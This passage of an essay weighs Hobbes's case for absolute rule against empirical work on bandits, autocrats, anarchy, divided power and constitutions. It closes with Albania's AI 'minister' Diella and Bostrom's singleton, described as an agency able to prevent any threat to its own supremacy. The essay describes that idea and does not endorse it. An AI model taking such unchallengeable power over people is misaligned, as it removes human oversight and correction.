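Olson found his answer in China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for suppressing bandits and for defeating the fairly large army of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Warlords taxed heavily and kept much of the money, yet most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson argues that a roving bandit takes everything he finds, since the next bandit will get whatever he leaves, and his victims soon have no reason to produce anything. A warlord like Feng is a stationary bandit, whom Olson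 compares to a rancher who waters his cattle. He intends to come back next year, so he gains by leaving people enough to keep working and by protecting them from other thieves.

In Olson's account, a ruler can emerge without a covenant. He says nobody has ever found a large society that made peace by general agreement. But his account supports Hobbes's view that even a selfish ruler has reasons to keep order.

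A simple calculation shows how much difference those reasons make. Suppose a country produces 100 if nobody taxes it and 100(1 − *t*) if the ruler takes a share *t* of output. Roving bandits take everything, so *t* is 100 per cent and people who expect them produce nothing. A ruler who lives on taxes collects 100*t*(1 − *t*), which is largest when *t* is 50 per cent. Output is then 50, and the ruler and his subjects get 25 each.

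If the rulers are a group who also earn 40 per cent of all after-tax income, their total income is 100(1 − *t*) × [*t* + 0.4(1 − *t*)], which is largest when *t* is one sixth, or about 17 per cent. A higher tax would bring in more revenue, but they would lose more in earnings than they gained in revenue.

| Who rules | Tax rate | Output | Rulers' income | Everyone else's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
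| Roving bandits | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One stationary bandit | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| A group earning 40% of after-tax income | 17% | 83 | 42 | 42 |

A bandit who stays and rules is much better for his subjects than bandits who rob and leave. Rulers who themselves earn part of the country's income are better still, though no less selfish. If they earned half of it, they would not tax the others for their own benefit at all. Olson uses this reasoning to defend democracy, because a majority of voters earns a large part of the country's income. He adds that a small lobby has hardly any such reason for restraint. If its members earn 1 per cent of national income, they benefit from stopping only when the country's loss reaches a hundred times their gain.

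The village monarchist was partly right, because a king does want his country to work well. But the king also controls the people who live there, and he taxes them as heavily as they can bear. His self-interest protects them only as taxpayers. He loses nothing by killing people who pay no tax, and he may gain if their land is worth more to him than their work.

### When the ruler is in a hurry

The model also assumes that the ruler expects to stay in power. In the example above, he could seize all 50 one year instead of his usual 25, but nobody would produce for him again. He would gain an extra 25 that year and lose 25 in every later year he would have ruled. Ignoring interest, this leaves him better off if his chance of losing power each year is above one in two. If his subjects also own cattle and tools worth 100, seizing everything gains him 125, and he is better off if that chance is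 above one in six.

Olson therefore thinks subjects are sincere when they shout "long live the king". An autocrat might promise never to confiscate anything, but no judge could hold him to it. He also cannot easily secure the succession, because anyone strong enough to install the next ruler could remove him, so he will not want such a person around. Olson concludes that dynasties are useful where autocracy exists, since a king who cares about his son's inheritance takes a longer view. But he says there is no historical example of a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected their subjects' property.

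Hobbes can argue that rebels make rulers worse by frightening them. His opponents can reply that absolute power gives a ruler good reason to be afraid.

Olson also assumes that the ruler mostly wants revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that real stationary bandits such as Stalin and Mao do not resemble profit-maximisers. Olson partly concedes this, saying that autocrats do most of their harm through their appetite for military power, prestige and territory, not through their palaces. But a ruler who wants glory will treat his subjects' prosperity as one means among others, and Hobbes thought that kings acquire such desires once they feel safe.

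### Armed groups in eastern Congo

Since the 1990s the government of the Democratic Republic of the Congo has had little control over much of the country's east, where many armed groups have operated. Sánchez de la Sierra (2020), in *On the Origins of the State*, used these groups to study when bandits settle in one place. His surveyors spent a week in each of 239 villages, working with local people to reconstruct what had happened there and at 411 nearby mining sites in each year from 1995.

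"On the Origins of the State: Stationary Bandits and Taxation in Eastern Congo" examines what armed groups did when the price of a mineral jumped. In 2000 Sony announced a new PlayStation that used coltan, and the price rose from 90 to 590 dollars a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. Carriers bring coltan out of the mines in sacks of up to 75 kilograms, so it is hard to hide. Attacks on coltan areas rose sharply, and then armed groups settled at the mines, set up customs posts and offered protection. Gold became much more expensive after 2006, but a miner's daily output of gold weighs a few grams and is easy to hide. Armed groups settled instead in the villages where mining families spent their money, sold work permits and taxed the markets.

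One group, the Nduma Defense of Congo-Renouvelé, controlled 108 villages by 2017. It took a census, collected a monthly poll tax, punished theft and tax evasion, and had its own anthem.

To find out whether villagers gained, Sánchez de la Sierra combined records of cattle purchases, weddings and migration into an index of welfare. Compared with villages that had no stationary bandit, villages under a militia scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher, and villages under Congolese soldiers running their own rackets scored about a third of a standard deviation higher. Villages under groups tied to outside interests did not score higher. Because bandits may choose villages that are about to prosper, he also looked at what happened after a 2003 peace agreement, when many groups withdrew for reasons that had little to do with any particular village. The benefit of a militia then looked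 larger, and the outside groups still brought none.

The evidence does not clearly show that bandits with local ties are kinder, although the tax example would suggest it. The soldiers seldom came from the same ethnic group as the village chief, and the benefit from militias came from the larger regional ones. Small village militias, whose members were nearly all local, showed no clear benefit, perhaps because they were too weak to keep other bandits out. The figures are also rough, because people were remembering events from many years earlier.

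A later study of the region, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* by Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues, tested what happens when a bandit loses his future income. It examined a military operation that stopped rebels from taxing villages. The rebels began plundering the people they had previously taxed. Where the government negotiated with rebels instead, this did not happen, but the negotiations encouraged new rebel groups to form. Olson's theory predicts the plunder very well. It also suggests that a half-successful attempt to remove a tyrant can leave his subjects worse off.

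### What unchecked rulers do to a country

The damage a national ruler does is hard to measure, because bad times often cause rulers to lose power. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accidents between 1945 and 2000. It compares each country's economic growth in the five years before the death with growth in the five years after.

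After these leaders died, economic growth changed more than it usually did in their countries. Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. For autocrats, the estimate is 2.1 points, and the effect was strongest where no party or legislature could restrain them. The death of a democratic leader had no detectable effect on growth. In China, growth averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent afterwards.

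A difference of 2.1 points is large. If two countries start equally rich, and one grows by 4.1 per cent a year under a good autocrat while the other shrinks by 0.1 per cent a year under a bad one, the first will be about 2.3 times as rich as the second after 20 years.

Jones and Olken found that, on average, growth neither rose nor fell when a leader died. Unchecked rulers varied more, but they were not reliably worse than their successors. A leader's time in office also did not predict whether growth would improve after his death. This gives no support to the idea that rulers steadily get worse the longer they hold power, or that long-serving autocrats steadily improve.

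A defender of absolute rule cannot rely on subjects to find a good autocrat. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated how much each leader had contributed to economic growth, and found that few had an effect they could distinguish from chance. If economists with decades of data cannot tell which rulers were good, people choosing one in advance will not do much better.

Other studies compare democracy with autocracy directly. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) used data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, including 122 changes to democracy and 71 changes back. Countries tend to become democratic just after a fall in income, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. The paper therefore used three methods. One adjusted for each country's earlier income, another modelled which countries were likely to democratise, and the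 third used the waves in which democracy spreads through a region. All three suggested that a country which becomes democratic is about 20 to 25 per cent richer after 25 years than it would otherwise have been.

That figure may be too high. Eberhardt, in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, a comment that borrows the original paper's title, showed that the result was sensitive to dropping a small number of observations. His own method gave a positive effect about half as large. *Democracy Does Not Cause Growth*, an Inter-American Development Bank paper, asked 165 experts why each country had democratised, and found no such benefit where the reasons had little to do with the economy. *Democracy in Decline* estimates that countries which fall from democracy into autocracy lose about 1.5 per cent of income on average, and 4 to 6 per cent after two decades, mainly because they lose free and fair elections.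 Doucette (2024), in *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?*, asks whether the more than 1,100 studies of this kind since 2000 had enough statistical power to detect an effect, and urges caution about the size of any effects they report.

The newest of these results fits Hobbes's distrust of divided power. In *The Political U*, Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026) divided about 170 countries into democracies, autocracies and hybrids of the two. The hybrids were about 20 per cent poorer than either of the others. Campos and his colleagues suggest that a hybrid regime lets several groups plunder the country while none of them has Olson's broad stake in its success. A hybrid regime differs from a well-ordered mixed government because its elections and courts are usually weak. Still, adding weak checks to an autocracy may not improve it.

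Unchecked rule probably makes a country somewhat poorer on average, but the studies disagree on how much. It is easier to establish that autocrats differ in their effect on a country's wealth than to establish their average effect.

### Power in the laboratory and in the death camps

Hobbes argued that a sovereign's position makes him less dangerous, but Niebuhr thought that power makes people more unjust. *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (Bendahan et al., 2015) tested how power affects leaders in a game played for money. Players assigned to be leaders decided how much they and their followers would be paid, and could choose options that gave themselves more but reduced the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 people, leaders chose these selfish options more often when they had more followers or a wider range of choices. In the second, with 240 people, those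 who scored well on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

The experimenters assigned the power, so the results cannot be explained only by greedy people seeking office. They count against a defence of absolute rule that depends on picking an honest ruler. But a player in a laboratory is closer to a roving bandit than to a king. He leaves with his winnings and never needs his followers again, so he lacks the interest in their prosperity that Hobbes and Olson relied on.

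Games and growth rates don't measure what people most fear from a tyrant, which is mass killing. Income per head might even rise after a massacre if the victims were poor. R. J. Rummel (1932–2014), an American political scientist, estimated in *Death by Government* (1994) that governments had murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting soldiers killed in battle. He attributed about 138 million of these deaths to totalitarian governments, 29 million to other authoritarian ones and 2 million to democracies.

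Rummel's totals are unreliable. He collected high and low estimates from published sources of very uneven quality and settled on a figure between them. He put Soviet killings at 62 million, while the historian Timothy Snyder, using research in archives opened after the Soviet collapse, estimates that Stalin's government deliberately killed about 6 million civilians, or 9 million including foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps. Tomislav Dulić examined Rummel's figures for Tito's Yugoslavia in 2004 and found them badly inflated too. The totals also depend on what counts as murder. Rummel at first left out most of the deaths in China's famine of 1958–62, then added 38 million in 2005 after deciding that Mao had known what his policies were doing. He later raised his estimate for colonial rule as well.

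The ranking of governments is more reliable than the death totals. Even on much lower estimates, the governments that killed the most of their own subjects in the twentieth century were ones that those subjects could not remove. Colonial killings fit this pattern, since a government may answer to voters at home while its subjects abroad have no say. But most autocrats did not kill on this scale. On Rummel's figures, the Soviet Union, Communist China and Nazi Germany account for about 70 per cent of the deaths.

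### How violent is life without a state?

Hobbes gave two examples of life without a common power: the native peoples of America, who he believed had hardly any government, and countries that had fallen into civil war. These cases are quite different, so evidence about one does not settle what life is like in the other.

The American archaeologist Lawrence Keeley argued in *War Before Civilization* (1996) that his colleagues had made prehistory look far too peaceful. Raids and ambushes killed only a few people at a time, but they happened so often that a typical tribal society lost about half a per cent of its population to war each year. At that rate, he calculated, war would have killed some two billion people in the twentieth century. The psychologist Steven Pinker extended the argument in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Violence accounted for an average of 15 per cent of deaths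 at 21 archaeological sites. He gave an average of 524 war deaths per 100,000 people a year for non-state societies that observers had described. He estimated that war, genocide and man-made famine together caused about 3 per cent of all deaths in the twentieth century.

The anthropologist R. Brian Ferguson reviewed Pinker's archaeological list in 2013 and found duplicate entries and sites with only one violent death. He argued that the remaining sites were unusually violent places, not a fair sample of prehistory. He had already argued that some famous tribal wars, such as those of the Yanomami in the Amazon, owed much to the steel tools, diseases and upheaval that came with expanding states. If so, these wars are partly evidence of how states affect their neighbours.

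In 2013, Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg looked at 21 societies of nomadic foragers, who live most like people did for most of prehistory. They found records of 148 killings. More than half had a single killer, and most were accidents, executions within the group, or the result of personal quarrels or family disputes. Fry concludes that such people rarely made war.

That conclusion matters for the history of war, but it weakens Hobbes's case less than it seems to. A killing by one jealous man is still a violent death, and the study counts killings but doesn't give a rate per head. The !Kung of the Kalahari had a reputation for gentleness, yet the anthropologist Richard Lee recorded killings among them at a rate of about 29 per 100,000 a year. That was several times the rate in most modern states, but less than a tenth of Pinker's average. Olson expected small bands to keep the peace by agreement,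 because each family gains noticeably from it, but he thought that large populations could not.

More recent work gives some support to each side. José María Gómez and colleagues (2016), comparing humans with other mammals, estimated that violence by other humans caused about 2 per cent of deaths among the earliest humans, far below Pinker's figure. Joerg Baten and colleagues (2023) examined injuries on more than 3,500 skeletons from the ancient Middle East. Violence peaked between about 4500 and 3300 BC, as people crowded into the first large settlements, and fell as states with laws developed. It rose again in the late Bronze and Iron Ages, when many states existed and fought one another.

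These findings suggest that people without a state are usually more likely to die violently than people in a settled modern one, though the size of the difference varies enormously. They do not show that the state has to be absolute. The safest countries in Pinker's comparison are mostly democracies with courts that can rule against the government.

### Somalia after the dictator

Anarchy today usually means a collapsed state, full of the weapons its army left behind. Somalia is the best-known example. Mohamed Siad Barre seized power there in 1969, and his forces killed tens of thousands of civilians in the north in the late 1980s. Rebels drove him out in January 1991, and for many years afterwards no government controlled the whole country.

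In *Better Off Stateless* (2007), the economist Peter Leeson compared 18 measures of welfare in Somalia for the last five years under Barre and for 2000–2005, and found that 14 had improved. Infant deaths fell from 152 to 115 per thousand births, life expectancy rose from 46 to about 48 years, and the share of people in extreme poverty fell from 60 to 43 per cent. Literacy and school enrolment got worse. Leeson limited his claim to Barre's government and did not argue that Somalia was better off stateless than under every possible government.

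His conclusion depends heavily on his choice of dates, which leaves out 1991 and 1992, when civil war and famine killed at least 200,000 people out of about seven million. Critics also point out that medicine improved almost everywhere over the period he studied, and that foreign aid and money from Somalis abroad helped. Much of the north also had a government. Somaliland declared independence in 1991 and built a state with its own police and elections, so a national average that includes it makes statelessness look better than it was.

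Famine returned to Somalia in 2011, when a weak government backed by foreign troops was fighting the Islamist group al-Shabaab, which kept many aid agencies out of the areas it held. About 258,000 people died. Leeson may still be right that Somalis became better off after Barre fell, since a dictator who bombed his own cities is a low standard for comparison. But a subject deciding in 1990 whether to overthrow him would have had to count the earlier famine, which came between his fall and the improvement.

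### Averages against worst cases

Hobbes compared a fairly ordinary king with a terrible civil war, while Locke compared a fairly ordinary state of nature with a terrible king, likening the dangers of the first to polecats and the second to lions. Some rough death rates show that either could win the argument by choosing the right examples.

| Case | Deaths per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| !Kung foragers (Lee) | 29 |
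| Soviet Union under Stalin (from Snyder's 9 million) | About 200 |
| Average non-state society (Pinker) | 524 |
| Somalia, 1991–92 | About 1,400 to 2,100 |
| Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, 1975–79 | About 5,000 to 6,700 |

These figures measure slightly different things. Lee counts killings, Pinker counts deaths in war, and the other three figures include people who starved. The last figure assumes that 1.5 to 2 million Cambodians died out of about 8 million. But the differences are far too large to be explained by definitions. On these numbers, a person might reasonably choose to live under Stalin rather than amid average tribal warfare, but would certainly choose life among the !Kung over life under Stalin, and almost anything over life under the Khmer Rouge.

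Comparing average harm helps only if we know how common each kind of tyranny and anarchy is, and even then people may differ over how much risk to accept. Suppose that anarchy always does 10 units of harm, while most tyrannies do 2 and a few do 100. Tyranny is then less harmful on average as long as fewer than about 8 in every 100 tyrannies are catastrophic. Someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome could accept these figures and still choose anarchy.

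The evidence gives some reason to worry especially about the worst cases under an unchecked ruler. Jones and Olken found that autocrats vary more than democratic leaders in their effect on growth. In *Electing for stability*, Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple found that output varied less from year to year in democracies in every decade from the 1960s to the 2010s. Anarchy has terrible outcomes too, but people can sometimes escape it by moving to the next valley. Escape was harder under the Khmer Rouge, who controlled the roads and the borders.

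Cambodia's killing stopped because Vietnam invaded, and Germany's because the Allies did. Bodin had said that a foreign prince might rescue the subjects of a tyrant. This safeguard works only where a foreign prince is strong enough to intervene.

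## Can power be divided without civil war?

Someone who fears both tyrants and civil war would like rival powers to restrain one another peacefully. Hobbes's regress argument seems to rule this out, because any chain of powers, each limited by the next, must end with someone whose power is unlimited. The twentieth-century philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Jean Hampton thought the chain could end somewhere else.

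### A chain that ends in a rule

Hart (1907–1992), an English philosopher of law, was answering John Austin, a jurist who had revived Hobbes's view of sovereignty in 1832. Austin defined the sovereign as the person or body that most of a society habitually obeys and that habitually obeys no one. In *Sovereign and Subject*, the fourth chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart tests this definition on an imaginary absolute king called Rex.

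Austin's definition works well enough while Rex lives. When he dies, his son Rex II issues a first order. Nobody has yet formed a habit of obeying Rex II, so by Austin's definition he is not sovereign and his order is not law. In a real monarchy it would be law at once, because people already accept a rule that the eldest son succeeds. Rex II cannot have made that rule, since his own authority depends on it. So even an absolute monarchy needs a shared rule to outlast one king.

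Hart adds that the shared rule can contain limits. People might accept that Rex makes the law, but that any law of his that imprisons someone without trial is invalid. Hart argues that such a limit takes away a power and need not impose a duty, whereas Hobbes assumed that a limit on the king must be a command backed by punishment. A chess player who moves a rook diagonally has failed to make a move, so he does not need punishing. In the same way, if Rex orders imprisonment without trial, the courts treat his order as void. He may still be the highest lawmaker, able to repeal everyone else's laws.

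Austin argued that the electorate was the unlimited sovereign behind limited legislatures like the American Congress. Hart objects that people act as an electorate only when they follow rules about who may vote and how, so those rules have to exist before the supposed sovereign can order anything. Some constitutions also contain provisions that nobody can legally amend, such as the first article of Germany's Basic Law of 1949, which protects human dignity.

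Hart is right that a legal system does not need a ruler with unlimited power. But he was explaining what makes something law, while Hobbes wanted to know what stops people from killing one another. Even if the law limits a ruler's power, the ruler might ignore the courts.

### Whoever interprets the rule

Hobbes can also reasonably reply that rules need an interpreter. Suppose Rex holds a man for six months before his trial and says this is not imprisonment without trial, but his judges say it is. If Rex's reading prevails, the rule does not limit him. If the judges' reading prevails, they can make the rule mean whatever they like, and they are the real rulers. If neither side gives way, they will have to fight. Hampton reconstructs Hobbes's case this way, and Thomas Walsh, in an essay for a London School of Economics blog, thinks it still succeeds.

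Magna Carta is a good example for Hobbes's claim that dividing power leads to civil war. In June 1215 King John accepted a charter that let twenty-five barons judge whether he had broken it and seize his castles if he had. By the end of August the pope had annulled the charter at John's request, and that autumn England was in civil war.

Hart answers the point about interpreters later in *The Concept of Law* by comparing a final court to the official scorer of a game. The scorer's rulings stand even when they are wrong, but the players can still say they are wrong because the scoring rule exists apart from his rulings. If he began awarding goals at random, the players would be in a different game and would probably stop playing.

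A court has the final say only on questions that people bring to it. The United States Supreme Court can settle what a tax law means, but it cannot impose a tax or command a regiment, and Congress can rewrite the law afterwards. Different bodies can therefore have the final say in different disputes.

Hobbes would ask who decides when the court and Congress disagree about which of them should decide. Sometimes nobody does, and the dispute ends only if they reach an understanding or one of them backs down, which may not happen.

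Absolute monarchy has a similar gap. Hobbes lets the sovereign name his heir, but a dead king cannot enforce his choice. In 1553 the dying Edward VI of England named Lady Jane Grey. His council proclaimed her queen on 10 July, but nine days later it proclaimed his sister Mary, whom an act of Parliament had placed next in line. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell 2014) studied 961 European monarchs who ruled between 1000 and 1800 and found that kings were less likely to lose their thrones where the crown passed to the eldest son. Kings themselves were therefore safer under a clear succession rule that they did not have to enforce.

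### "What shall force the army?"

In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that command of the militia "without other institution, maketh him that hath it sovereign." But in *Behemoth*, his later history of the English Civil War, he writes that if people do not know their duty, an army might force them to obey, "but what shall force the army?" He concludes that the power of the mighty rests only on the opinion and belief of the people.

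Enforcing commands involves another regress. A general can have a deserter shot only if someone else is willing to fire. The chain of enforcement has to end with people who obey because they think they should or because they expect everyone else to obey, so it does not end in a person with unlimited power.

Hume made the same point in his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, writing that a sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion."

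Hampton's argument that subjects only lend a ruler their power also applies to his enforcers. Zenzinger explains in *Critical Notice* that Hampton's sovereign needs people to catch dangerous criminals, but each of them would rather leave the risk to others. A ruler therefore has to win their cooperation before he can compel anyone. If they can withdraw it, his power is limited regardless of the law.

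*The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), by the political scientist Milan Svolik, gives an idea of how this limit works in practice. It examines how 303 authoritarian leaders lost power by unconstitutional means in the decades after the Second World War.

| How they lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
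| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

These figures show whom a dictator should fear, but not how risky the job is, because they leave out the many dictators who died in office or retired under their own rules. They also show that Hampton's limit may do little for ordinary subjects, because officers who overthrow a dictator often install another. The opinion of a few thousand armed men limits the ruler, but those men may be happy to let him rob everyone else.

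Every ruler's power is limited in practice, and the question is whether ordinary people can impose those limits in an orderly way. In her later work, Hampton treated elections as a means of doing this, since voters can withdraw their support from a government without having to defeat it in battle.

### Two groups and a ruler

Subjects who want to stop a ruler have to act together, and he can pay some of them not to. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) models this as a coordination problem. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui 2012) turns that model into a laboratory game.

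Suppose a ruler governs two groups, A and B. If he robs neither, he gets 6 and each group gets 8. If he robs A and gives B a share of the loot, each group can then give way or resist. Resisting reduces a group's payoff by 1 and succeeds only if both groups do it. The table lists the payoffs to the ruler, A and B, in that order.

| | B gives way | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| A gives way | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 2, 8 |
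| A resists | 8, 1, 9 | 0, 7, 7 |

If the ruler, A and B meet only once, the ruler can rob A unopposed. B gets 9 by keeping quiet and at most 8 by resisting, so B keeps quiet. A knows this and gives way. The robbery cuts the total from 22 units to 19, but it leaves the ruler and B better off.

The result can change if the game continues. Suppose the groups agree to resist any abuse of either group. If either group ever fails to resist, neither will resist again, and the ruler will rob both in every later round, leaving them 2 each. If B helps A, B gets 7 now and 8 in each later round. If B takes the bribe, B gets 9 now and 2 in each later round. By taking the bribe, B therefore gains 2 once but loses 6 in every later round. If *d* is the chance that each round leads to another, the expected number of later rounds is *d*/(1 − *d*). B does better to help A when 6*d*/(1 − *d*) is more than 2,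 that is, when *d* is more than 1/4. A ruler who expects both groups to resist would get 0 from robbing A, so he leaves A alone.

Neither group has to be kind for this to work, so even Kant's devils could manage it. But the groups must agree on what counts as abuse. If A thinks a new tax is robbery and B thinks it is an ordinary tax, B won't help resist it, and A will conclude that B has broken the agreement. A constitution can help by setting public limits in advance, so that each group knows them and knows that the other does too. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* lists clear public limits among the conditions that economists generally think a constitution must meet to enforce itself.

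Weingast applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. In the early 1680s the Tories had largely supported the Crown while it attacked their rivals, the Whigs. James II then turned on the Tories, and leaders of both parties invited William of Orange to invade. The Bill of Rights of 1689 reads rather like a list of lines the king may not cross: he may not suspend laws, raise money or keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent.

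Well-known legal limits on a ruler can also help officials refuse to carry out abuses. Dragu and Polborn argue that these limits affect what administrators expect of one another when a ruler asks them to violate people's rights. A policeman who refuses such an order alone may lose his job, but he has much less to fear if he expects the whole station to refuse.

### When the abuse succeeds

The repeated game has other stable outcomes, some of them grim. The ruler might rob A in every round while B does nothing. B gets 9 a round, more than the 8 it would get under an honest government, and A gains nothing by resisting alone. The ruler has no reason to change either, as long as he expects that robbing both groups would unite them against him. He might also rob both groups forever, because each is afraid to resist by itself. Chen and Ordeshook (1994) point out that when several outcomes are stable,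 people may settle on one that nearly all of them would prefer to avoid.

The United States has a constitution that lasted, but its division of power did not prevent a civil war. *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (Mittal and Weingast, 2013) argues that American democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except over slavery. The limits on government that protected white citizens did not protect the people they enslaved. White citizens tolerated that arrangement for decades, then fought a civil war over it that killed more than 600,000 people. Hobbes would have pointed out that the state and federal governments each claimed the obedience of the same people. After the war, according to the same paper, stable democracy returned "for white males".

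The laboratory results are also fairly discouraging. Cason and Mui had people play the game for money. In one version, each round had a seven in eight chance of leading to another, far above the one in four that the agreement needs, yet rulers still abused at least one group in 88 per cent of rounds. The figure fell to 53 per cent when A and B could privately send non-binding signals of what they intended to do. They defeated 65 per cent of attempts to divide them when both had signalled that they would resist, but only 7 out of 263 when only the victim had. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, found similar rates of abuse and resistance when small groups rather than individuals made each decision.

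Hobbes wanted the sovereign to control who may speak to crowds, and this experiment suggests why a ruler would find that useful. The rulers in the game also tended to target any beneficiary who had helped a victim. When the experimenters hid which beneficiaries had helped, beneficiaries resisted more often. A secret ballot gives voters similar protection.

### Regimes in the middle

*Toward a Democratic Civil Peace?* (Hegre, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2001) found that firm democracies and harsh autocracies both had few civil wars between 1816 and 1992, while regimes between the two had the most. If divided power led to war as reliably as Hobbes thought, democracies with strong courts and parliaments should have had more civil wars than dictatorships. Recent upheaval did not fully explain the pattern, because the middling regimes were more prone to civil war even after they had time to settle.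 They were also the least likely to last, and democracies were the most likely.

The middle of this range offers some support for Hobbes. A king who can no longer crush his rivals, but whose parliament cannot yet restrain them peacefully, is in roughly the position Hobbes warned about. The same pattern, though, is no reason to prefer an autocracy to a firmly established democracy.

The higher risk of civil war found in regimes between autocracy and democracy may result from how those regimes were measured. In *The Effect of Political Regime on Civil War*, James Vreeland (2008) examined the Polity index, which Hegre and his colleagues and many others had used to place countries on a scale from autocracy to democracy. Two of its components concern political participation, and coders could put a country near the middle of the scale because its factions were fighting. Researchers who used the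 index were therefore partly using political violence to predict civil war. When Vreeland removed those components, the higher risk in the middle of the scale disappeared.

Jones and Lupu (2018), in *Is There More Violence in the Middle?*, counted more than a hundred studies, whose results conflicted, of whether violence is more common in regimes between autocracy and democracy. Their own method did not assume the shape of the relationship in advance. They found the most consistent support for the idea when they looked at minor civil conflicts, and none when they looked at government repression.

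Fjelde, Knutsen and Nygård (2021), in *Which Institutions Matter?*, come closer to testing Hobbes's own claim because they separate elections from other restraints on government. They found that elections mattered less for civil peace than a strong civil society and the power of legislatures and courts to restrain the executive. This counts against Hobbes's view that such restraints caused civil wars. But peace may also make it easier to build good courts, and no study of this kind can entirely rule that out.

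### How long constitutions last

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, studied national constitutions adopted since 1789 and found that half could be expected to fail within about 19 years. At a constant failure rate, only about one in forty would survive for a century. This is consistent with Maistre's doubts about written constitutions, but the study also found that detailed constitutions tend to last longer than short ones, whereas he thought that each written article made a constitution weaker. Constitutions also lasted longer if they were reasonably easy to amend and if more groups had taken part in making them.

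The short life of constitutions is better evidence that written limits are not enough than that divided power fails. Many of the constitutions in the study belonged to dictatorships, and countries often replace one without fighting. The American Constitution counts as a survivor despite the Civil War. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, argue that a lasting constitution has to lower the stakes of politics as well as set limits. A party that expects to lose an election and try again in four years has much less reason to fight than one that expects to lose its property.

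Chilton and Versteeg (2020), in *How Constitutional Rights Matter*, compared the rights in national constitutions with what governments did. Writing down individual rights such as free speech made little difference, but writing down rights that people exercise through organisations, such as the right to form a union or a political party, made more of a difference. This fits Weingast's model fairly well, because a union or a party already has members who can resist together.

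### What subjects have to judge

Weingast's groups have to recognise abuse of power, which is easier than founding a state. Maistre's view that human reason is too corrupt to be trusted with politics therefore counts less against them than against founders, who have to foresee how dozens of offices will work together for generations. Voters only have to decide whether the present government is tolerable, and they can correct a mistake at the next election. Judges have to decide whether an official had the power to do one particular thing.

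Voters do not need to be very good judges of candidates for the majority to choose well. Suppose 101 voters each have a 55 per cent chance of picking the better of two candidates and decide independently. The majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time, and larger electorates will do better still. However, if each voter has only a 45 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 16 per cent of the time. The gain also disappears if the voters all make the same mistake because they believe the same newspaper or hate the same minority. A pessimist has good reason to worry about that, but a single ruler can share the same hatred, and nobody can outvote him.

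Voters may also see the abuse and not mind it. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) asked Americans to choose between imaginary candidates, some of whom supported undemocratic measures such as ignoring court rulings. Only a small fraction of voters would abandon a candidate they otherwise preferred over such measures, and strong partisans were among the least willing to do so. These partisans were much like group B, which can see that the ruler is robbing A but gets a share of the loot.

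## Proposals for an AI sovereign and the arguments they repeat

A machine has no political party or relatives to favor, so it may look like a better judge than a ruler or his voters. Albania tried a small version of this idea in 2025.

That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed as a minister a computer program called Diella, which had started the year as a chatbot for the government's online services. Its job would be to assess bids for public contracts. According to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Rama promised a country whose public tenders would be "100% free of corruption". When parliament approved his cabinet, the government played a recorded video in which Diella, an avatar in traditional dress, claimed to have no ambitions or personal interests. Maistre gave a similar reason for letting the pope judge kings, since he thought an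 old, unmarried priest would want nothing for himself. (Rama did not make this comparison.)

IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that built Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) says there is no sign that anyone misused Diella itself. There may have been little to misuse, since a year after the appointment officials had only just drafted the project's technical specifications, according to the head of the procurement agency.

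The main opposition party has asked the Constitutional Court who is responsible for any decisions Diella makes. Rama has since announced a second system, Gjoni. He now says anyone with doubts will be able to check the procurement process by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*.

An AI sovereign would be an AI system, or an agency that rules through one, with final power to make and enforce decisions over people. Diella has no such power, but several writers have described machines that would have it, or something close to it. Some want such a ruler, others only explore the idea, and a few warn against it. Most do not present their case as a revival of Hobbes, Maistre or Schmitt, so any resemblance usually has to be inferred from the reasons they give.

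### Singletons and sovereigns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary used in proposals for an AI sovereign. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls matters such as taxation and territory.

A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. Bodin's sovereign could likewise be a king or a whole people. But a singleton is not always an absolute sovereign, because its inhabitants might choose its goals through elected representatives.

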